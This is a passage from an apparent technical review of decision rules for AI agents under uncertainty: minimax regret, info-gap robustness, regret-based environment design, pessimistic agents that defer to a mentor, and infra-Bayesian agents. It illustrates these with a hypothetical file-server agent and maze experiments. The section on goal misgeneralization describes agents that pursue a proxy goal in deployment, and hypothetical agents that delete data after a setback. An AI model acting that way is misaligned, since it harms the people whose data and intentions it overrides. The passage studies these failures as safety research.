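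Saday and colleagues built learning algorithms for both measures and compared them with a maximin algorithm that must know the size of the shifts in advance. They averaged the results over 100 runs and recorded the total shortfall below the target. This total is called "lenient regret", but it does not compare an action with the best alternative.

In the first experiment, the shifts had a maximum size of 0.5. The critical-radius algorithm learned to meet the target consistently, while the maximin algorithm performed poorly when it assumed a maximum that was half or four times the true one. When the maximum was 1.5, no setting could guarantee the target and every algorithm kept falling short, though the version with p = 2 had the smallest shortfall.

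The second experiment chose insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The patients reported how much carbohydrate they were about to eat, with errors that had a standard deviation of 32, or about two slices of bread. Both satisficing algorithms did better than maximin given the wrong error size, but maximin given the right size did best. Satisficing therefore suits a doctor who knows the target blood sugar level but not how wrong the patients' reports will be.

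Zhao and colleagues measure fragility in units based on a predictor's past errors, and show how much extra reliability lowers the guaranteed result. Under certain conditions, each additional unit of protection lowers the guarantee by an amount equal to the fragility of the matching decision, and raising the reliability level lowers it most where past errors are sparse. In the earlier example, the 95th smallest of 99 past errors was 0.06, which let the agent guarantee 52 by archiving. If the 97th were 0.2, raising the reliability from 95 to 97 per cent would lower the guarantee to 38. On a standard resource-allocation problem, their framework achieved between 23.2 and 97.7 per cent more than two other robust methods. The comparison covers the whole framework, including a maximin version, so it does not show how much setting a target contributed.

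These methods treat each choice separately. Ruan and colleagues extended robust satisficing to MDPs in 2023, with a target for the policy's expected return. An agent could also calculate info-gap robustness for a whole task by solving the robust Bellman equation for a small allowed error ρ, then increasing ρ until no policy could guarantee the required return. This works because enlarging the uncertainty set can never raise the guaranteed return, but rectangularity still makes the agent more cautious.

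A target for the whole task can also make the agent take more risk after a setback. Suppose the server agent has two batches of files, estimates that somebody needs a share of 0.02 of each, and must reach a total of 110. Archiving both batches is the most robust plan. But if somebody needs a tenth of the first batch, archiving it yields only 50, and the agent needs 60 from the second. The agent expects archiving the second batch to yield only 58, so archiving now has a robustness of zero, while deleting has a robustness of 0.02. The agent therefore deletes the second batch just after learning that its estimate for the first was badly wrong. A designer can prevent this by setting a separate requirement for each batch or by letting the agent report that it will miss the total.

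### Testing policies over sampled models

Engelen and colleagues' procedure for building a "portfolio" of policies automates part of RDM. It divides the range of the unknown parameters into 100 cells, calculates the best policy for the middle of each cell, and estimates the regret of every policy in every cell. It then groups policies that do badly in the same cells and keeps one from each group.

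The simplest example is a machine part with an unknown amount of slip between 0 and 1. A single setting of 1/2 has a largest regret of 1/4. Preparing three settings reduces this to 1/16, and preparing five reduces it to 1/64, provided the machine uses the best one. In a simulated data centre where returns could reach 2,080, the largest regret in 1,000 random test cases was 14.28 for one policy, 3.86 for two and 0.80 for ten. Building the portfolios took about 45 minutes for a model with only 330 states.

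The agent then must find out which policy suits its environment. Engelen and colleagues let it try the policies repeatedly and favour those that did well. With ten policies, the agent had identified the best one in about half the runs after 10,000 trials, although the recommended policy was by then almost as good. That many trials is acceptable in a simulator or for small adjustments to a cooling system, but not on the server, where a single trial of the wrong policy could destroy the payroll records.

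The procedure covers the middle steps of an RDM study. It generates strategies, tests them and finds where they fail, but it does not revise the model after a failure, add an action such as checking a sample, or assess whether the range of parameters is right. The algorithm of Shazman and colleagues automates less, because it draws all its samples from one estimated model. People still have to supply the possibilities for both.

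### When the agent abandons its own plan

An agent that acts in steps can also be time-inconsistent, which means that it makes a plan and then, at a later step, prefers a different action from the one it planned.

Suppose the server agent can delete the files only tonight. If it holds them until tomorrow, it can then either archive them, with a payoff of 59 − 100u, or wait, with a payoff of 10. The payoff for archiving is slightly lower than before because of the delay. The table shows each option's largest regret.

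| When the agent compares its options | Delete | Archive tomorrow | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 910 | 51 | 90 | Archive tomorrow |
| Tomorrow, against the options that remain | – | 51 | 49 | Wait |
| Tomorrow, still including deletion in the comparison | – | 51 | 90 | Archive |

One evening, an agent using minimax regret plans to archive the files the next day. By then it has learned nothing new, but it can no longer delete them. Losing that option reduces the regret of waiting, so the agent waits instead of archiving. This happens because minimax regret is menu-dependent, meaning that removing one option can change how the agent ranks the others.

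Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, propose the remedy in the last row, keeping lost opportunities in the comparison. They prove that an agent doing this never reverses its preferences as long as it receives no new information. In one of their examples, a student keeps putting off studying until tomorrow when comparing only the options that remain, but not when lost opportunities still count. Counting them has a clear benefit for a software agent, because its owner can rely on the plan it announced. Many philosophers and economists nevertheless consider it irrational to care about options that no longer exist.

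A different problem is that new information can make an agent abandon its plan. In Savage's ladder example, the minimax regret plan was to test the old ladder and use it if it passed. If it passes, it could still be defective, because a defective ladder has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the agent then recalculates regret, the largest regret is 9 for using the old ladder and 2 for buying a new one, so it buys a new one and ignores the test it planned to follow. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* explains more generally that if an agent starts with every possible probability distribution and updates each one separately, any result that is possible in every state leaves it with every distribution again, so it learns nothing.

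Maximin has a similar weakness when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one unknown probability affects two states in opposite ways. An agent that plans before it knows which state it will start in should toss a coin between two actions in the second state. Once it is in that state, it prefers to take one of them with certainty.

Several remedies deal with new information, and each has a cost:

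- **Rectangular beliefs.** Maximin agents whose sets of probabilities are rectangular do not reverse their preferences, and under further assumptions neither do agents that minimise expected regret. Halpern and Leung note that real problems often do not satisfy this condition. Imposing it anyway leads to the unnecessary caution in the example with three folders.
- **Weighting by evidence.** Under Halpern and Leung's weighted version of minimax regret, "defective" has a weight of 0.05 after the ladder passes, so the weighted regret of using the ladder is 0.45 and the agent follows its plan. Further conditions are necessary for this to work in every problem.
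- **A prior that justifies the plan.** For an agent that may randomise, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* proves that a minimax regret plan is also the best plan under a particular "least favourable" prior, when one exists. Updating that prior supports the plan at every later step. But the prior depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. For the ladder, it gives an 82 per cent chance of a defect before the test. If a fall cost 100 instead of 10, it would give 29 per cent, although nothing about the ladder had changed.
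- **Planning around later choices.** The agent predicts what it will prefer at each later step and chooses its first action accordingly. The same paper develops rules of this kind, which need probabilities for what the agent will observe but not for the underlying facts. They also let the agent discard possibilities that the data make very unlikely, so it could still use a ladder that passed. But if the server agent knows that it will wait tomorrow, it has to accept a largest regret of 90 instead of 51.

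Infra-Bayesian agents avoid reversals by using their own update rule. The simplest remedy is commitment, in which the agent plans for every result it might observe and then follows the plan without recalculating. People find this hard. The paper's example is a regulator that rejects a drug even though the trial data satisfy its own published rule. A programmer can easily enforce commitment, but an agent that only follows its plan will also continue when it meets something the plan did not cover, such as a link to another team's folder. For the server, a reasonable compromise is to have the agent follow its plan for every result it listed in advance, and stop and ask the owner about any other.

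## Experiments with agents trained to minimise worst-case regret

The planning methods above calculate regret from an explicit set of models. Many agents have no such set and learn by trial and error in simulation, so their later behaviour depends on which situations they met in training. Regret-based environment design chooses those situations. A program called the adversary picks simulated worlds where the agent's regret is high, the agent trains on them, and the adversary looks for new ones. If this works, the agent learns a minimax regret policy, whose largest regret over all the worlds is as small as possible.

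### Why the adversary looks for regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach. A developer supplies a simulator with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls and the goal in a maze. Each complete choice of settings is a level, which corresponds to a future in the earlier sections. Picking levels at random, which researchers call domain randomisation, treats them all as equally likely. Having an adversary pick the levels where the agent scores lowest leads to maximin.

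An adversary rewarded for making levels difficult soon produces impossible ones, for example by walling off the goal. The agent then gets no reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Regret is zero on an impossible level because even the best policy fails there. An adversary rewarded for the agent's regret therefore has to build levels that can be solved but that the agent does not yet solve.

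Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates regret with a second agent, the antagonist. Both agents attempt the same level, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's score minus the main agent's. The adversary, which designs the levels, and the antagonist train to increase this difference, while the main agent trains to reduce it. Faster solutions score higher, so the difference tends to be largest on the easiest level that only the antagonist can solve, and the levels become harder as the main agent improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that the main agent has a minimax regret policy if it cannot improve against the other two and they cannot jointly improve against it, but training may never reach that point.

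The agents attempted unfamiliar mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained against an adversary that was itself trained to make mazes difficult, and none for agents trained with domain randomisation. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the other two groups in none.

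They also prove a result about tasks where success and failure are clearly separate. Suppose successes score between 0.9 and 1, failures score between 0 and 0.1, and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. That policy's regret is never more than 0.1. A policy that fails on one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.8 there, so minimax regret rules it out, however rare the level is.

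### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Rare levels matter most when an agent could learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study a mouse that gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to that corner earns almost as much as one that looks for the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse that learned to go to the corner may still navigate the maze skilfully but miss the cheese.

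Finding the cheese is the true goal and reaching the corner is the proxy goal. A level is "proxy-distinguishing", or "revealing" for short, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a fixed amount C. In the remaining levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly loses no reward.

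Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Let returns range from 0 to 1, and let revealing levels make up a share α of the training mix and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after deployment. In practice, training only gets within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets that standard in training but, in deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls short of the best true return by more than βC.

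The proof builds such a policy by having it pursue the proxy goal on every level. The policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on revealing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

Theorem 2 concerns training that gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret. An agent that can see the whole level could act optimally on every level, so this minimum is zero. The trained policy therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on every mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix, however rare the revealing levels were in training. If the adversary finds only a mix within η of the worst one, the bound becomes ε + η.

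In a server version, suppose the agent trains on simulated servers, and on 999 out of 1,000 nobody needs any of the flagged files. On the remaining server somebody needs them all, and the logs contain a warning about this. An agent that ignores warnings and always deletes scores 910 points lower on that server than if it had waited, but this lowers its average by only 0.91 points. Training could therefore produce this agent if it stopped within 1 point of the best average, but not if it reduced the largest regret to 1 point.

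The second kind of training has a much harder target, though. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy is within ε of the best average on every possible mix of levels if and only if its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. Theorem 2 shows what minimax regret training achieves when it succeeds, but not whether any algorithm can succeed. Similarly, Theorem 1 proves that a misguided policy can pass, but not that training will find one.

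### Results in three grid worlds

To see what training does in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze on a 13 by 13 grid. In the second, the mouse should find the cheese, but on ordinary levels a dish is in the same place, so the mouse could learn to go to the dish instead. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Collecting every key makes sense on ordinary levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, but wastes time on revealing levels, which have 10 keys and 3 chests.

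The experiments compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay samples levels at random, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could, for example, move walls or the mouse's starting place, but could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

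Each regret-based method was run with two estimates of regret, both of which subtract the agent's current average score on a level from a best score. The first uses the highest score the agent has ever achieved on that level, and the second uses the highest possible score, which a separate program calculates. Revealing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the training mix, with 0 and 100 per cent included for comparison.

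| Maze | Wrong goal | Share of revealing levels that domain randomisation needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Most versions did better than domain randomisation at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Collect unnecessary keys | About 10% | ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best score |

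Regret-based training usually helped because the adversary picked revealing levels much more often than random sampling did. The strongest version, ACCEL with the true best score, was very robust in all three mazes at every share above zero. The weakest was level replay with the estimated best score. Level replay can store a revealing level only after random sampling has produced it, whereas ACCEL can make many variants of one it has found.

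Longer training only partly closed the gap between domain randomisation and the regret-based methods. When revealing levels made up 0.1 per cent of levels in the dish maze, agents trained with domain randomisation gradually stopped learning the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

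In the main experiments, the regret-based methods could not find revealing levels when the training mix contained none. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere when it changed a level, and the agent learned the right goal even though the original mix had no revealing levels. But the designers had to make the cheese's position changeable. A server simulator in which links never lead out of the flagged folder cannot teach an agent to check for such links, whichever levels the adversary picks. For cases where no revealing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert when it notices an unfamiliar situation.

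The theorems also assume that the reward is correct on revealing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in such unusual cases. Regret-based training could make the consequences worse. A reward error on one level in 10,000 barely changes an average, but if it makes the agent's regret look high, the adversary will pick that level repeatedly and the agent will learn the error thoroughly.

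### Maximin training and impossible levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran these methods with an adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret. If the level set includes a maze whose cheese is walled off, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so maximin ranks a mouse that runs to the corner as high as any other. More generally, a maximin agent has no reason to score higher on any level than the best policy could score on the worst level.

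The results were worse than this argument implies. In the corner maze, the adversary filled about 80 per cent of its store with unsolvable levels for most training mixes, although only about 18 per cent of randomly generated ordinary levels are unsolvable. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from. For a maximin agent to learn anything in such mazes, a designer would first have to identify and remove the unsolvable levels.

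### When regret cannot fall to zero

Theorem 2 requires that the agent can see everything relevant about its level. When it cannot, even the best policy will have some regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that this irreducible regret can stop an agent from learning.

One experiment is a game with 64 levers. Pulling the right lever gives a reward of 1, and pulling any other gives −1. In each level, the adversary either shows the agent which lever is right or hides it, and hiding it makes the rewards and penalties ten times as large. The agent can then only guess, so its regret stays high however long it trains, and an adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing these levels. An agent that used level replay with exact regret trained on almost nothing else, and it failed to pull the right lever even when it was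 shown which one was right.

This agent satisfies minimax regret because the rule depends only on the largest regret, which comes from the hidden levels. The same thing could happen in the server example if some servers had no access logs and the agent had to treat each batch as a whole. On those servers, archiving gives the lowest worst-case regret, which is 50. On servers with complete logs, the agent could choose the best action every time. But a policy that archives there too, without reading the logs, never has a regret above 50, so it also satisfies minimax regret.

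Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to such cases, with a weaker bound. The loss in deployment can reach ε plus the difference between the smallest possible worst-case regret and the unavoidable regret on the deployment levels. For an agent that works only on servers with complete logs, this difference is 50.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains the agent in rounds, starting with ordinary regret-based training. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose, and a new adversary picks from levels the agent can tell apart from those. Beukman and colleagues prove that further rounds keep the original guarantee and never increase the worst regret on the remaining levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi always pulled the right lever when it was visible and guessed as well as the other agent when it was not. In tests with simulated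 walking robots, it scored 257 on a four-legged "ant", compared with −50 for level replay.

In the server example, the agent would learn in the first round to archive where there are no logs, and in the second to use the logs where they exist. The method requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels, which may be impractical outside a simulator. Beukman and colleagues also designed their experiments to have high irreducible regret. They say the problem rarely appeared in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to lead the adversary reliably to the levels where regret is highest. Better estimates could therefore make irreducible regret a more common problem.

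### Estimating regret without knowing the best policy

*TRACED* (2025) explains that the best policy is unknown in complex environments, so researchers use measurable substitutes for regret. One, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than it had predicted. Another, Maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the agent's predicted score from its highest score so far on the level. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), positive value loss is significantly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy. Maximum Monte Carlo reduces this bias, but misestimated regret "remains a fundamental challenge".

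*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two estimates of regret, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation simulator, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the agent's success rate, and positive value loss was so noisy that it gave mastered levels similar scores to useful ones. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels it could already solve. Training worked well when the paper instead scored solvable levels by the agent's true failure rate, which is close to regret. This suggests that the problem was the estimates rather than the idea of training on regret. The same score did badly when the sample included unsolvable levels, because the agent always fails on those.

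Rutherford and colleagues chose levels by learnability rather than regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, so it is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. To test robustness, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found those on which each agent did worst, and measured its success rate on them again. Learnability beat the existing regret-based methods on this test in three kinds of environment, but it applies only to deterministic tasks that the agent either passes or fails.

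Learnability may be a poor way to find levels that reveal a wrong goal. Suppose a mouse that has learned to go to the corner still finds the cheese by accident on 2 per cent of its attempts at such a level. The level's learnability is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary maze that the mouse solves half the time. If a success is worth 1, the mouse's regret is 0.98 on the revealing level and 0.5 on the ordinary maze. The revealing level therefore ranks above the ordinary maze by regret but well below it by learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a defence against goal misgeneralization.

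*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer estimate of regret. It gives a level a high score when the agent reaches a position it predicts is promising and then does badly. The paper tests the estimate in mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to unlock a door. Level replay with either of the older estimates did extremely badly there, and learnability also did poorly, but replay with the new estimate did much better. A generator that builds the maze while the agent explores it did better still, especially in larger mazes, but training with it took about four times as long.

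Mead and colleagues score any level that the agent has never solved as zero, to avoid rewarding impossible levels. This could completely hide a wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner never solves the levels that would reveal its wrong goal, so the adversary would discard them even though it needs them most.

Something similar probably happened in the keys and chests maze. A mouse seldom gets a high score by chance when there are only three chests, so its highest past score underestimates the best possible score, and its estimated regret is too small. Calculating the true best score meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which is feasible for a small maze but not for an agent working on a company's file server.

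PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the main agent's score with the antagonist's, rather than with the main agent's own past scores. But if both agents had learned to run to the corner, their scores would be the same and the estimated regret would be zero.

### From mazes to deployed agents

In small simulated worlds, researchers can separate causes that they could not separate in a deployed system. They can set the share of revealing levels exactly, calculate the true best score, and change only the method that picks the levels. The results are good evidence that regret-based training can correct a wrong goal and that bad estimates of regret can prevent it from doing so.

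The percentages are specific to these mazes and can't be used to work out how many unusual servers a file-management agent should train on. In the dish maze, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust, even when revealing levels were rare.

The experiments above train agents from scratch, but many deployed agents go through several stages of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. Most of the agents were trained on one target and then on another. Brown and Young then had the agents choose between pairs of other objects, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two targets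 shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents learned much less about what was new in the second target. A developer who added regret-based training at the end might therefore leave part of an earlier goal in place. Brown and Young used ordinary reward training in both stages, so they did not test whether an adversary would find and remove the remaining preferences.

A more basic limitation is that the cheese mazes cannot test whether an agent avoids doing damage, because nothing the mouse can do scores lower than staying still. A mouse that runs to an empty corner scores zero, the same as one that never moves. On the server, by contrast, deleting files by mistake is much worse than leaving them alone.

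Regret does not distinguish a missed gain from damage of equal size. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this objection to measuring performance against the optimum in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They propose comparing performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, and count anything below that baseline as detrimental.

To measure how detrimental an agent's behaviour is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. For the server, this might be a disk full of random data. Losing one unimportant file puts the agent slightly below the baseline, while wiping the disk takes it most of the way to the second reference point.

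A maze experiment could use the same comparison if the mouse could break things that people value and could stop and ask. Researchers could then count how often the mouse, under each kind of training, leaves the world worse than it would have been without it.

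## When the agent's model leaves out the truth

Minimax regret, info-gap robustness and RDM protect an agent only against futures it can represent. Suppose the flagged folder contains a link to another team's live data, and deleting the folder destroys that data too, for a payoff of −10,000. If the agent's model has no such links, every earlier result stays the same. Simulating a million futures instead of a thousand would not help, because each would just be another value of u.

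The agent could add a column to its payoff table for anything it has not thought of, but it would then have to choose the payoffs in that column. If it enters −10,000 for every action, all the actions have the same worst case and maximin cannot choose between them. The column does not affect minimax regret, because every action has zero regret there. If the agent enters −10,000 for Delete and Archive and 10 for Wait, both rules select Wait. But that result only reflects the agent's own decision, made when it chose the payoffs, about which actions are safe when its model is wrong. Info-gap cannot use the column until somebody decides how far it is from the estimate.

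### Choosing the set of futures

Because the agent has to specify its set of futures in advance, Dominitz and Manski accept that decision theory covers "known unknowns" but not "unknown unknowns". They say that if the set is too small, the agent will discard some good actions because another action looks at least as good in every future in the set. On the server, an agent that considers only shares up to 0.04 discards archiving, because deleting has a higher payoff at all of them. They add that if the set is too large, the agent keeps actions that it could have ruled out. For example, an agent that could rule out very high shares could also discard the option of restoring an old backup. Having that option made the minimax regret agent wait instead of archiving.

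An agent that assigns probabilities to a list of possible futures cannot use those probabilities to check whether the list is complete. Any future missing from the list has a probability of zero, and adding one lowers the probabilities of the others.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems built on current machine learning will handle this problem better than people do. They point to how machine-learning researchers treat missing data, usually by assuming that missing values resemble the recorded ones. In an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4 per cent. With no assumption about the people who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

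They recommend weaker assumptions that limit how much the missing cases can differ from the recorded ones. In the earlier server example, the logs covered 70 per cent of the flagged files, and somebody needed 2 per cent of those. If the share needed among the other files is at most 10 percentage points higher, u is at most 0.05, and an agent using minimax regret deletes the files. If the difference could be as much as 20 points, u could reach 0.08, and the agent archives them. The agent cannot tell from the logs which limit is right, so it would have to find out why some files have no logs.

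Dominitz and Manski reviewed published methods for missing data and did not test any AI agents. A current agent can look up these methods and calculate the ranges correctly, but choosing a believable limit is harder, and their paper has no evidence on how well agents do that. They acknowledge that some new kind of AI might find a better approach.

### An agent that trusts its most pessimistic model

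One response is to give the agent so many models that the truth is almost certainly among them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent of this kind. It starts with a probability for every world model in an enormous collection, such as all those that a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory. It also has a mentor, either a person or a policy that its designers already trust, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent does the following:

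1. It updates the probabilities of its world models using everything it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a number β that its designers have chosen.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return over those models is highest. This lowest return is the policy's pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the return the mentor would get.
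5. If that return exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose the server agent assigns 97 per cent probability to a model in which deletion affects only the flagged folder, and 2 per cent to one in which it follows links. If β is 0.95, the agent needs to include only the first model and may delete. Raising β to 0.98 means it must also include the second, which makes deletion unattractive.

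The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the collection contains a penalty model that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event has not occurred, no observation can favour the true model over the penalty model. If β is high enough, the penalty model therefore stays in the agent's set, and any action that would cause the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then picks something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes the event for the first time with a probability of at least

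1 − (1 − β)/p,

where p is the penalty model's initial probability. If p is 0.001, a 95 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.99995.

The designers do not need to have thought of the event. If the mentor never deletes files through a link, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either. This comes closer to protecting against unforeseen harm than any of the three candidate methods. It also helps that the mentor chooses the action instead of approving the agent's choice. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person asked to check a dangerous sequence of actions might not recognise the danger, even if that person would never carry out the sequence.

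The pessimistic agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The three candidates would give different protection even with the same models. Suppose that causing some new event yields a return of 1 if it is harmless and 0 if the penalty model is right, while avoiding it yields 0.4 in both cases. The pessimistic agent avoids the event. An agent using minimax regret causes it, because its maximum regret is 0.4 for causing the event and 0.6 for avoiding it. If an RDM analysis tested 1,000 models with a required return of 0.5, causing the event would fail only under the penalty model,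 while avoiding it would fail under all 1,000. For info-gap, the sets of models grow as β rises, so the agent could define robustness as the highest β at which a policy still meets the requirement. It would then avoid the event at a requirement of 0.4 and cause it at 0.5.

The theorems assume that the collection contains the true world model, and Cohen and Hutter have no practical way to calculate with a collection large enough to contain it. They ran no experiments, and they don't prove a limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level or how many questions it asks on the way.

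The strength of the guarantee also depends on the initial probabilities, since a penalty model that starts with a tiny probability requires a β even closer to 1. A common approach is to favour simple models. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious reason to think that simple environments are more likely, and so criticise earlier work by Hutter and Shane Legg for taking this approach.

The theorem applies to welcome events as well as harmful ones. The more pessimistic the agent is, the more often the mentor has to be the first to try something new.

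### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, lets an agent choose a policy without an exact model of the world. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that specifies only part of how the world behaves. For example, it could specify how often the server's disks fail but leave open what its users will do. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected payoff over the set. If the truth is in the set, the agent can expect at least that much, even if it could never model the users exactly.

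The choice rule is therefore maximin over distributions. If the agent has defensible probabilities for its hypotheses, it can use them to average over the hypotheses. Otherwise, it can pool the hypotheses into one larger set.

The update rule that keeps such an agent to its plan works as follows. The agent stores each possibility as a probability distribution μ with a weight λ and an offset b, and values a payoff f at

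λ × (average of f under μ) + b.

After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of μ that fits what it saw. It then adds to b the payoff it would have expected in the cases the observation ruled out. Finally, it rescales all the possibilities in the same way.

Suppose one of two backups, A or B, is current. Restoring the current one is worth 10 and restoring the other is worth nothing. A log names the current backup correctly 90 per cent of the time, so a plan to follow the log has an expected payoff of 9 whichever backup is current. The log then names A. If the agent updated each possibility separately, B could still be current, so restoring A would have a worst case of 0. Choosing by coin toss would have an expected payoff of 5 whichever backup is current, so the agent would ignore the log. The infra-Bayesian update gives different values.

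| Current backup | Chance that the log names A | Offset from the ruled-out case | Value of restoring A | Value of restoring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

If B is current, the log would have shown B 90 per cent of the time and the plan would then have gained 10, which gives the offset of 9. The worst value is now 9 for restoring A and 0 for restoring B, so the agent follows its plan.

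Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems. Most of these are bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" with unknown chances of a reward. In the first bandit, the chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other, and it may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does better in the worst case than a Bayesian agent that is certain of the wrong chances. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that treats all the allowed values as equally likely would also choose the second arm. An agent using minimax regret would too.

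In the second, more informative bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a probability of being in one and always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

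| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right probability and far better than one with the wrong probability. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times as high. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling that arm 99 times.

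These experiments test what happens when an agent has the wrong probability for a danger it knows about. Every agent's hypotheses included the possibility of a trap, and an infra-Bayesian agent without that hypothesis would have no reason to avoid the better-looking arm. The experiments therefore do not show that the theory protects against futures an agent has left out, although that problem is the theory's main motivation.

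A more philosophical objection is that the worst-case rule mixes ignorance with dislike of risk. An agent's owner should decide how much risk it accepts, while its knowledge depends on its evidence. But a broad class of risk-averse rules is equivalent to taking the worst case over some set of weighted distributions with offsets. A designer can make an agent more cautious by enlarging this set, even when the agent knows just as much as before.

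The two attitudes can lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent can bet any amount at even odds that a stranger will need a certain file, and suspects the chance is slightly above half. If it is risk-averse but assigns this a definite probability, it might make a small bet. If it considers every chance from 40 to 65 per cent possible and acts on the lowest, it bets nothing. If the range is 51 to 65 per cent, it bets everything it has.

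The usual defence is that considering the worst case provides a guarantee, rather than expressing a preference for safety. An agent can also hold several hypotheses, including one in which the stranger is predictable. It could then make occasional bets and stop if it kept losing. This is a good answer for small, repeated bets, but it doesn't help an agent that could destroy the payroll records on its first attempt.

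### Measuring harm against not using the agent

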